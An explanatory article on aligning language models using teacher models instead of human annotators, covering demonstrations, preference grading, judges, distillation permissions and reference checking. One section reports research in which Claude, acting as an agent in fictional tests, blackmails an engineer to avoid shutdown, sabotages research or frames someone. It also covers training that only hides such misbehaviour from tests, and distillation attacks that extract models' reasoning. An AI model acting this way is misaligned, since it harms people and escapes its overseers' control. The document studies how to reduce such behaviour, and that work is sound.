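# Aligning a language model with a teacher model instead of human annotators

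## From human annotators to a teacher model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of web pages and books. This phase, called pre-training, gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to respond to requests. Alignment is the further training that turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers that are true and safe to act on.

To align a language model, developers have usually paid people to write sample answers and to compare answers written by the model. A second language model (the teacher), usually stronger than the model in training (the student), can do both jobs instead. The student can learn to imitate the teacher's reference answers, or a judge can compare the student's answers with them. A judge is any language model that scores or compares answers, and it may be the teacher itself.

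### The two jobs of an annotator

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI turned the pre-trained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a procedure for which they hired about 40 contractors. Most later work either copies this procedure or tries to make it cheaper.

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure, and the two together can strain the kidneys, especially in older people, people with kidney disease and people who also take a diuretic. A simple "yes" is therefore wrong, though it is tempting because both are everyday medicines. A good answer explains the risks, distinguishes occasional from daily use, and suggests asking a pharmacist about an alternative such as paracetamol.

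An annotator's first job is to write that good answer, called a demonstration, from scratch. InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate each demonstration word by word. But the model sees only one good answer to each prompt, so it learns nothing directly about how bad the plain "yes" would have been.

The annotator's second job is to rank several answers to the same prompt, nearly all of them written by the model itself. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with two answers, one marked better.

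There are two common ways to use the pairs. The older one trains a reward model, a network that scores answers so that the difference between two scores reflects the odds that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Because the reward model only approximates the annotators, a language model that trains too hard against it learns to give answers that score well without being good. A penalty limits this by keeping the language model close to its SFT version. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly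 on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

The source of the answers in each pair also matters. Answers are on-policy when they are sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Pairs built from another model's answers may correct mistakes that the model being trained would never make and miss the ones it does make.

RLHF worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. But the human labels that a teacher model has to compete with were imperfect. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that the training aligned the model to the preferences of one group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

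### How models took over each job

Researchers replaced human annotators with teacher models mainly to save money and time. *TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a human preference label costs about 30 cents and takes about 37 seconds, while a label from GPT-3.5-turbo, then a cheap commercial model, costs about a twentieth of a cent and takes about two seconds.

Both jobs began to pass to models in December 2022. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) automated the writing. GPT-3 received eight sample instructions at a time, six hand-written and two from its own earlier output, and wrote a new one, then an input and an answer to go with it. A filter dropped instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. Starting from 175 hand-written tasks, this process produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 items and found only 58% of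 the answers acceptable and 54% of the items sound in every part. Yet fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, against 40.8 for a version of InstructGPT trained on human demonstrations. It seems that much of what a raw model learns from demonstrations is what an answer looks like. That is not enough for the ibuprofen question, where a well-formed wrong answer is worse than a clumsy one.

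*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) next replaced human annotators with a model for part of the ranking. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to make a model harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote down principles, prompted the model to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to them, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A language model then read pairs of answers alongside a randomly drawn principle and picked the less harmful answer. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

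In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google removed the human labels from the mixture and compared AI supervision directly with human supervision. On summarisation, people preferred the AI-supervised model to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from 71% of the time, and the human-supervised model to the same SFT model 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

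Open-source developers still lacked large amounts of data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following written definitions of each score. It also wrote a critique of every answer. The dataset has since become a standard testbed for preference training.

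Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, then dropped the outside grader. Their student model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five against a fixed list of criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process. Over two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its scores agreed more closely with human rankings. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

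Teacher models now produce far more data than any team of contractors could write. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset contains roughly 30 million samples drawn from nine openly available models. But about 97% of the samples are mathematics and code, and fewer than 40,000 are ordinary chat.

### Three arrangements that share a name

Researchers use "AI feedback" and "self-improvement" loosely, and the terms cover at least three arrangements with different limits.

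In the first, the student supervises itself, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues, and receives no outside knowledge. If it has never learned that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, it will probably leave the interaction out of all four of its answers and fail to mark them down for the omission. Zhang and colleagues object more generally that self-supervision depends heavily on the quality of the base model, and that the best-known success started from a sophisticated model with 70 billion parameters.

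In the second, a teacher supervises the student by providing reference answers, grades or both. UltraFeedback is an example, as is the main experiment of Lee and colleagues, in which a large model labelled data for a much smaller one. The boundary is not sharp, because they also tried a labeller the same size as the student, and people still preferred the result to the SFT baseline 68% of the time. The drawback of using a teacher to grade is that it must grade every new batch of student answers.

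The third arrangement is a hybrid in which the student grades itself, using the teacher's answer as a reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, answer some 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts once each, at a total cost of around 40 dollars. The student first learned to imitate those answers through SFT. It then wrote five answers to each prompt and compared all ten pairs using the reference, making about 600,000 comparisons without calling the teacher again. A student that knew nothing of the drug interaction could find it in the reference and mark down the answers that left it out. The paper describes the method as needing no external human or AI feedback. It also uses the term "semi-self-improvement", which is more accurate because the student produces the grades itself but relies on the teacher's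 knowledge to do so.

People are still involved in all three, because somebody has to supply or seed the prompts, choose the criteria and check the outcome. The criteria have more influence than their length suggests. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to encode some of the designers' own preferences, even without annotators.

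| Work | What models supplied | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 52,445 instructions, with inputs and answers | 175 tasks; a spot check of 200 items |
| Bai and colleagues | 182,831 harmlessness comparisons | 16 principles for the comparisons; 42,496 prompts designed to provoke harm; 135,296 helpfulness comparisons |
| Cui and colleagues | Scores and critiques for 255,864 answers | Four criteria with score definitions; many of the source prompts |
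| Yuan and colleagues | 10,906 preference pairs over two rounds | 3,200 sample answers; the rankings used to filter 1,630 grading examples |
| Shi and colleagues | About 60,000 reference answers and 600,000 comparisons | Grading instructions; human-labelled test sets for the judge |

The table leaves out the human data used to train the models themselves. GPT-4 could grade for UltraFeedback because OpenAI had aligned it with human feedback. Yuan and colleagues took their new prompts from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had aligned with over a million annotations. One of the two students that Shi and colleagues trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through Meta's full post-training. Sometimes human and model feedback are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues started by training a small grader on 40,000 "human" preferences, but a quarter of them came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the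 grading.

So "annotation-free" is a matter of degree, and Wang and colleagues were careful to qualify it with "almost". Current practice still includes some manual work. NVIDIA lists the labelling of the training data for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a model from August 2026, as a hybrid of automated, manual and synthetic methods.

### How few labels are enough

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) used about as few human annotations as anyone had. It started with the pre-trained Llama 3 8B, 5,000 sample answers from a public dataset and 4,000 human scores. Annotators scored two answers to each of 2,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The model then produced its own training data.

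The base model generated 100 million new prompts after being shown a few seed prompts at a time. Most were common requests, such as travel plans, and few were detailed medical questions, so the researchers grouped the prompts into a million clusters and took one prompt from each of 50,000 clusters in each of ten rounds. In each round, versions of the student wrote 200 answers to every prompt, and a judge trained on the human scores picked the best. The researchers then restarted SFT from the base model on all the data collected so far. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the judge gave them, instead of taking the single score it printed, raised the judge's accuracy as much as fine-tuning on the 4,000 human labels had.

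On five benchmarks graded by GPT-4o, the final model averaged 8.22, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta aligned with millions of human annotations, averaged 8.25.

That is an impressive result, but most of the gain came from SFT. The base model scored 4.00, and SFT on the 5,000 sample answers alone brought it to 7.94. Ten rounds of self-supervision, on 512 high-end GPUs for about five days, added the remaining 0.28. Models probably wrote most of those sample answers, which came from the Daring Anteater dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024), by the dataset's makers, states that models generated approximately 93% of it, chiefly an aligned version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. A random draw of 5,000 would contain only about 350 items from other sources. Yasunaga and colleagues present ALMA as a base model aligning itself without help from external models, but it looks more like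 brief training on teacher answers followed by a long period of self-supervision.

The 9,000 labels are therefore close to the minimum needed for good general chat, as judged by another model. The researchers do not claim parity on other tasks and largely leave safety to future work.

### The work in order

A project that uses a teacher for both jobs follows roughly these steps. Projects that use self-supervision skip the second step, and some projects stop after the third.

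1. Collect prompts from users, public datasets or a model, and write down what a good answer must do. The ibuprofen question is one prompt among tens of thousands.
2. Choose a teacher that handles such prompts well, have it write a reference answer to each, and throw out the bad ones.
3. Fine-tune the student on the reference answers.
4. Sample several on-policy answers to each prompt from the student. One may warn about the kidneys while another just says yes.
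5. Have a judge grade them, with a rubric, the reference answer or both, and compare some of its grades with human judgement before relying on the rest.
6. Train on the grades, either by pairing a better answer with a worse one for DPO or by using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.
7. Return to step 4 with the updated student, whose mistakes will have changed.
8. Test the finished student on new prompts, with people labelling a small set. For drug questions, those people should include a pharmacist.

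## Choosing a teacher and producing reference answers

A good teacher answers the project's prompts well, is cheap enough to run on all of them, and comes with permission to train on its answers. Some training methods also need the probabilities the teacher assigns to each word. Permission became harder to assume in 2026 because leading American labs stepped up their efforts to detect and block unauthorised training on their models' output.

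### What makes a good teacher

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular set of prompts. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had analysts mark six models' answers to two sets of questions. On 40 maths and reasoning questions, Llama 3.3 70B got 34 right and GPT-4o got 30. On 160 business and finance questions, GPT-4o got 109 right and Llama got 74. A team that picked Llama based on the first set would have got wrong answers to more than half of its finance prompts.

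A safer way to choose a teacher is to give each candidate model about a hundred of the project's own prompts and have someone who knows the subject grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

The most capable model is not always the best teacher, because a student model can pick up its teacher's habits along with its answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher for a dataset about ethical dilemmas. They chose it over the more capable Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to train away.

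Price is now a minor concern for ordinary chat. Shi and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 because it did well on chat benchmarks at a moderate price, and they paid about 40 dollars for 60,000 answers, one for each prompt. Eight answers per prompt would have cost about 320 dollars. Human work costs far more, since each finance question that Krumdick and colleagues collected took about an hour to create. So it rarely makes sense to save money on the teacher, especially as weaker references tend to make a weaker student.

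Some methods need the teacher's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A student with access to these probabilities can learn from the teacher's whole distribution instead of just the token the teacher picked. The score averaging in ALMA also needs these probabilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, expose all of them. Commercial services usually return only text, or text with the probabilities of a few leading candidates. Text alone is enough for SFT and DPO, which need only finished answers from the teacher.

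### Permission to train on the answers

Distillation means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. That doesn't necessarily make it legitimate to distill another developer's model.

According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from training an AI model on Claude's output without prior permission, and its commercial terms forbid using the service to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI and Google had similar clauses against competing models in 2025. These rules presumably also cover a teacher that only grades or critiques the student's work, since grades and written critiques are output too.

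Licences for open-weight models differ on whether developers may use a model's answers to train other models. Meta's Llama 3 licence barred developers from using the model's answers to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence, released three months later, allowed this if the name of any resulting model they released began with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed distillation.

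The labs now enforce their terms. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October it had new defences, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they reduced the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

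OpenAI has concentrated on the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated conversations to make models reproduce that reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, sets out countermeasures that range from changes in model training to account enforcement. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that students trained on exact reasoning in coding and defensive security did better than students trained on summaries of it. Developers who want to teach reasoning therefore lose something if they can see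 only the teacher's final answers. For a question about ibuprofen, though, the final answer is what the student has to learn.

These defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic's classifiers raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request it has blocked. KIberblick also recounts an unconfirmed complaint posted anonymously on Hacker News in November. The poster's company allegedly had 24 hours to prove that it was not distilling Claude. It said it trained no models and suspected that its automated regression tests had set off the alarm. Anthropic had not commented two days later. A script that distils a teacher by sending 60,000 prompts in bulk and saving the answers looks much more suspicious than a regression test. A project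 should either get written permission or use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows training, and in both cases keep a dated copy of the terms.

### From prompt to reference answer

The prompts should resemble what users will ask, so real ones are best. Models write prompts that are too neat. When Kutasov and colleagues had Claude invent users, the users introduced themselves by name, explained far more of their situation than a real person would, and wrote in well-organised paragraphs. A real user is more likely to type only "can i take ibuprofen w lisinopril". The researchers had Claude review and rewrite each prompt to correct these faults.

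To get varied training documents, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document and split each type into several subtypes. Claude then wrote several documents within each subtype together, which made them less likely to repeat each other. The same method works for prompts. For example, a model could list kinds of medicine, then kinds of patient, then individual questions. Whatever their source, some prompts should go into a test set before the teacher answers any of them.

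The teacher then receives each prompt with instructions on who the answer is for, how long it should be and what to do when unsure. These instructions do not have to appear in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user's message, and deleted them before training. The student then learns to behave as if it had received the instructions.

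Sampling several answers to each prompt helps show where the teacher is unsure, because the answers may differ there. Out of eight answers to the ibuprofen question, perhaps seven mention blood pressure, five mention the kidneys and one gives a dose that is too high. The project can keep the best answer or merge several. If the answers end in a number, it can take the most common number. For prose, a judge can pick the best answer, but that answer may still lack something that another one contains.

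Finally, the project filters out refusals, answers that are cut off, near-duplicates and answers that fail a check on their content. Shi and colleagues also dropped training examples longer than 2,048 tokens. If the samples disagree on a prompt, it is better to have a person review it than to drop it automatically, because dropping every such prompt will keep the easy ones and lose the ones the student could learn most from.

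### Merging many attempts

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, built a training method around merging. Their method has no stronger teacher to write references. The student makes several attempts, and a frozen copy of the student, as it was before training, combines them into a "pseudo-reference" that takes the place of a teacher's answer. For open-ended questions, one training step works like this:

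1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The frozen copy reads all eight, without the original prompt, and writes a single answer that reconciles their differences.
3. The frozen copy turns this pseudo-reference into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor.
4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against each criterion. An answer's reward R is the share of criteria it meets, so meeting four out of five gives 0.8.
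5. Reinforcement learning makes the better answers more likely. Each answer's weight is (R − m)/s, where m is the mean reward of the eight and s is their standard deviation. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the answer that scored 0.8 gets a weight of +1.

So the method gets its references from the student, but it still relies on an outside judge.

Jayalath and colleagues tested it mainly on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. They held out 500 of these and scored answers to them against criteria that physicians had designed. Before any training, they compared merging with several ways of picking one of the eight answers:

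| How the final answer was produced | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| The attempt with the highest average token probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The attempt that the other seven make most probable | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The attempt that the model itself rates best | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| All eight merged | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

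Picking barely helped, while merging added five or six points out of a hundred.

Training then gave the students most of this gain, and sometimes more. Gemma rose from 0.35 to 0.43, Qwen from 0.39 to 0.43 and Llama from 0.29 to 0.38. The trained students write one answer per question, while merging requires nine, so they use about a ninth of the computing power. Imitating the pseudo-references through SFT worked less well, bringing Gemma to 0.37 and leaving Qwen and Llama about where they had started.

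The effect of merging is easier to see in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, merged answers differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems for Qwen and 7.4% for Gemma. Where they differed, the merged answer was right more than 80% of the time. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong.

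One of those problems defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i and asks for the result of applying F 2,002 times. The first step gives z₁ = (1/137 + 2i) ÷ (1/137) = 1 + 274i. Applying F three times returns the original number, and 2,002 is one more than a multiple of three, so the answer is also 1 + 274i. All eight of Gemma's attempts contained arithmetic errors; one, for example, had an extra division by 137 in the first step. The merged answer avoided the errors and kept the sound steps.

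With eight earlier attempts as input, Qwen's new answer reached 0.85, while a majority vote reached 0.81. With only one earlier attempt, the new answer was hardly better than that attempt (0.80 against 0.79), so the gain with eight is not just the benefit of a ninth try.

The health results call for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-4o graded the students both in training and in the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o accepts. Second, merging can only use what is in the attempts. If eight attempts each contain an arithmetic slip in a different place, the correct version of each step still appears in some of them, but merging cannot supply a fact the student never learned. The gains also stop once training has made the student's answers so similar that merging has little left to reconcile.

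A project with a strong teacher can merge the teacher's attempts in the same way, which takes nine calls per prompt. Jayalath and colleagues did not try this, but it is probably the better use of the idea for questions that depend on knowledge.

### Facts and values

Most reference answers combine facts, such as the effect of ibuprofen on the kidneys, with value judgments, such as whether to answer a medical question at all, how bluntly to warn, or what to do when a user wants help getting around a safety rule. A stronger teacher gets more of the facts right, and people can check them. Developers can't look up the right value judgments, so they have to decide what they want, write it down and include that text in the teacher's prompt.

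Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a text of this kind. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority that all other training should agree with.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of training on it to fix a problem called agentic misalignment. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude works as an autonomous agent and has an opportunity to do something seriously wrong for the sake of its goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

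The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. SFT on these helped surprisingly little. The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt during sampling. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the decision to humans. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but with these instructions it explained its ethical reasons more often, and training on the new answers nearly eliminated the misbehaviour.

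In the most efficient dataset, which was unlike the tests, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For each section of the constitution, Claude invented situations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, then wrote and revised prompts based on them. Claude was instructed to follow the constitution when answering each prompt. A new instance of Claude then read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

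| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, answered with extra instructions | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger version of the previous dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

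Most of the benefit came from the final rewrite. Without it, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Skipping the prompt revision raised it only to 2%. Claude Sonnet 4 was both teacher and student, so superior knowledge in the teacher cannot explain the result. The teacher wrote better answers than the student would have because it was given the principles and a second chance to apply them.

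The advice carried over to tests in which Claude acted on its own and used tools, even though the training data contained only conversations. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on scenarios like the tests.

Training on material other than conversations also improved models' behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on articles about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, all written by language models. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models also learned the constitution's content better from articles than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers.

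Training on test-like scenarios generalized much less. It reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate audits, so the tests no longer detect a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmails anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

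Even with the better methods, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", as if they had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. They also tested only Anthropic's own models, so we don't know how well the methods work for a small open-weight student.

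### How references go wrong

Reference answers can be wrong even when they are fluent and detailed. MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversational ability, includes GPT-4's reference answers for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 by hand and found 15 incorrect or inconsistent.

One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose a suitable formula:

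Area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

It also put in the right numbers:

Area = ½ |0(1 − 3) + (−1)(3 − 0) + 3(0 − 1)|

The middle term is −3, so the sum is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6 and the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the middle term as +3, got a sum of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. In fact, (−1, 1) is not on the line y = x, which passes through (0, 0) and (3, 3). The explanation is tidy and consistent with the wrong result, so a hurried reader might well accept it. A student trained on this reference would learn the mistake, and a judge that relied on it would mark correct answers wrong.

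A project can catch many such errors before training:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem again by another method | Slips such as the wrong sign | A misunderstanding that affects both methods |
| Compare several samples | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | Mistakes that the teacher makes every time |
| Look up the claims in a trusted source | Invented or outdated facts | Omissions, and errors in the source |
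| Run a program | Faulty arithmetic and broken code | The wrong formula, and most of what is in prose |

The triangle's area can also be found by taking the side from (0, 0) to (3, 3) as the base. This side is 3√2 long and the third corner is √2 away from it, so the area is half their product, which is again 3. The second attempt should start from the question alone, because a model that sees the first solution may follow it.

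Comparing samples works well against random slips. If slips make one answer in five wrong, two independent answers will both be wrong only one time in 25, and seldom in the same way. Comparison works less well against gaps in the teacher's knowledge, because every sample shares them and the agreement looks like confirmation. The MATH-500 results are another reason to be cautious about agreement, since the majority was usually wrong when the merged answer differed from it.

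Source checks start from the claims in an answer, so they don't detect omissions. This matters for medical answers, where every sentence can pass while the most important warning is missing. The remedy is to also list the warnings in the source and look for each one in the answer.

A program is the most reliable check when the question allows one, but somebody has to translate the question into code and may make mistakes. Comparing the results can also go wrong. Jayalath and colleagues compared final answers to maths problems as strings of characters, which can reject ½ when the other answer is written as 0.5.

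None of these checks applies to values. The nearest equivalent for values is the rewriting step of Kutasov and colleagues, in which a new instance of the teacher compares the answer with the written principles. That instance may misread the principles in the same way as the first, so people should read a sample as well. People also disagree with one another, even when they have a correct reference to compare against. Krumdick and colleagues gave three analysts such a reference and had them mark each of 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on only 54%, and the researchers discarded 13% as ambiguous.

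### The reference answer for the ibuprofen question

For the question whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a finished reference might read:

An occasional dose of ibuprofen is unlikely to harm most healthy adults who take lisinopril, but you should ask your doctor or pharmacist before taking it regularly. Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and make lisinopril less effective, and the two together can strain your kidneys.

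You should ask before taking even one dose if you are over 65, have kidney disease or heart failure, take a diuretic ("water tablet"), or are dehydrated, for example after vomiting or diarrhoea.

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is often a better choice for pain or fever, at the dose on the packet. A pharmacist can tell you whether it suits you. If you have been taking ibuprofen every day, you should keep taking your lisinopril and call your doctor, who may want to check your blood pressure and kidneys.

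The interaction, the risk groups and the alternative are facts that can be checked against the medicines' product information. The values are reflected in how the answer is written. It gives a usable reply in the first sentence instead of refusing, keeps the stronger warning for the people who need it, and leaves the decision about regular use to someone who knows the patient.

A weaker draft might leave out dehydration, even though everything it does say is true. The other samples might have the same gap, so a pharmacist should look for this kind of omission.

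## Grading the student's answers

After SFT on the reference answers, the student answers each prompt several times and a judge grades the results. Suppose it gives these five answers to the question whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril:

- A: Yes, it's safe. Both are everyday medicines.
- B: An occasional dose is fine for most healthy adults. Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure, though, so ask your pharmacist before taking it regularly.
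- C: An occasional dose is fine for most healthy adults, but regular use can raise your blood pressure and strain your kidneys. Ask a doctor first if you are over 65, have kidney disease or take a diuretic. Paracetamol is often a better choice.
- D: No, you should never combine them. Ibuprofen will damage your kidneys.
- E: Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain your kidneys. Paracetamol is a safer choice for most people.

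Answer C is clearly the best and A the worst, but B, D and E are harder to rank. How well a judge ranks them depends on the form of the grade, the judge's instructions and whether the judge has a reference answer to compare them with.

### Four forms of grade

Scoring is the grading method that takes the least compute, at one call to the judge per answer. Scores are also comparable across prompts, at least in principle. But a judge that scores from 1 to 5 may well give both answers B and E a 3.

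In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, which is 10 for five answers and 28 for eight. The resulting ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, or whether any of them is good. However, pairwise judging tends to be more accurate than scoring. When Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges, direct comparisons matched the human choice 72.3% of the time, compared with 67.8% for choices inferred from scores out of five.

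A checklist, or rubric, shows which requirements an answer met, but longer rubrics take more computation to apply. *Rubricon* (2026) analysed expert-written rubrics for HealthBench and found an average of 14.7 criteria per rubric, so checking five answers one criterion at a time would take about 74 calls. A judge can also check the whole list in one call, but *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of verdicts on individual criteria, found this less accurate.

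A written critique conveys the most, since it can explain that D is right about the kidneys and wrong to forbid a single dose. But it takes more text, and a training method that needs a number or a preference can't use it directly. Some projects therefore ask for a critique before the verdict, hoping to improve the verdict. The evidence is mixed. In tests by Shi and colleagues, asking for an explanation first lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 71.2%, while *RubricEval* found that explicit reasoning helped.

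The best evidence for pairwise comparison comes from human experts. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys graded model-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had created the answers at three quality levels, so they knew the intended order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that order and 0 is no relation to it, the attorneys' pairwise choices reached 0.908 and their rubric scores 0.150. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' order more closely when it compared answers than when it used the rubric.

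That result concerns ranking, and a rubric still helps identify what is wrong with an answer. Rubrics also combine well with ranking. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to compare two answers using it (*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, measured this in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. On pairs of answers to ordinary requests for help, the 7-billion-parameter model showed a bias towards the first answer 82.3% of the time, the 13-billion model 51.2% and the 70-billion model 37.3%. Newer judges are probably better, but *SoK* still lists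 position bias among the weaknesses of pairwise judges.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the judge picks B over E both times, B wins. If it picks whichever comes first, the two verdicts cancel out. Xu and colleagues turn this into a reward for reinforcement learning:

Reward = ½ × (1 if the answer wins when shown first + 1 if it wins when shown second)

An answer can score 0, ½ or 1. The DPO training data includes only preference pairs on which both verdicts agree.

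Bao and colleagues had a judge model vote several times on each pair of answers, half the time in each order. They dropped pairs where the winner led by fewer than two votes and trained reward models on the rest. With a 13-billion-parameter judge, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of helpfulness pairs, compared with only 64.8% without the voting. Using more than six votes brought no further gain.

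Judging each pair twice, with the answers swapped, doubles the number of judgements but doesn't make the judge better at comparing answers. If the judge always picks the first answer, every pair ends in a tie. Shi and colleagues judged each pair only once in their training runs. A project that does this should at least randomise the order of the answers, which turns a systematic bias into noise.

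### Measuring similarity to the reference

Perhaps the simplest use of a reference is to reward answers that resemble it. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, so it needs no judge. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that used it directly as a reward. But word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. "Ibuprofen can strain your kidneys" and "Ibuprofen can't strain your kidneys" share four words out of five but contradict each other, while "NSAIDs may impair renal function" makes a similar claim to the first and shares no words with it.

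BERTScore copes better with paraphrase. A small language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects its meaning in context. For each token of the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the answer, and then averages these similarities:

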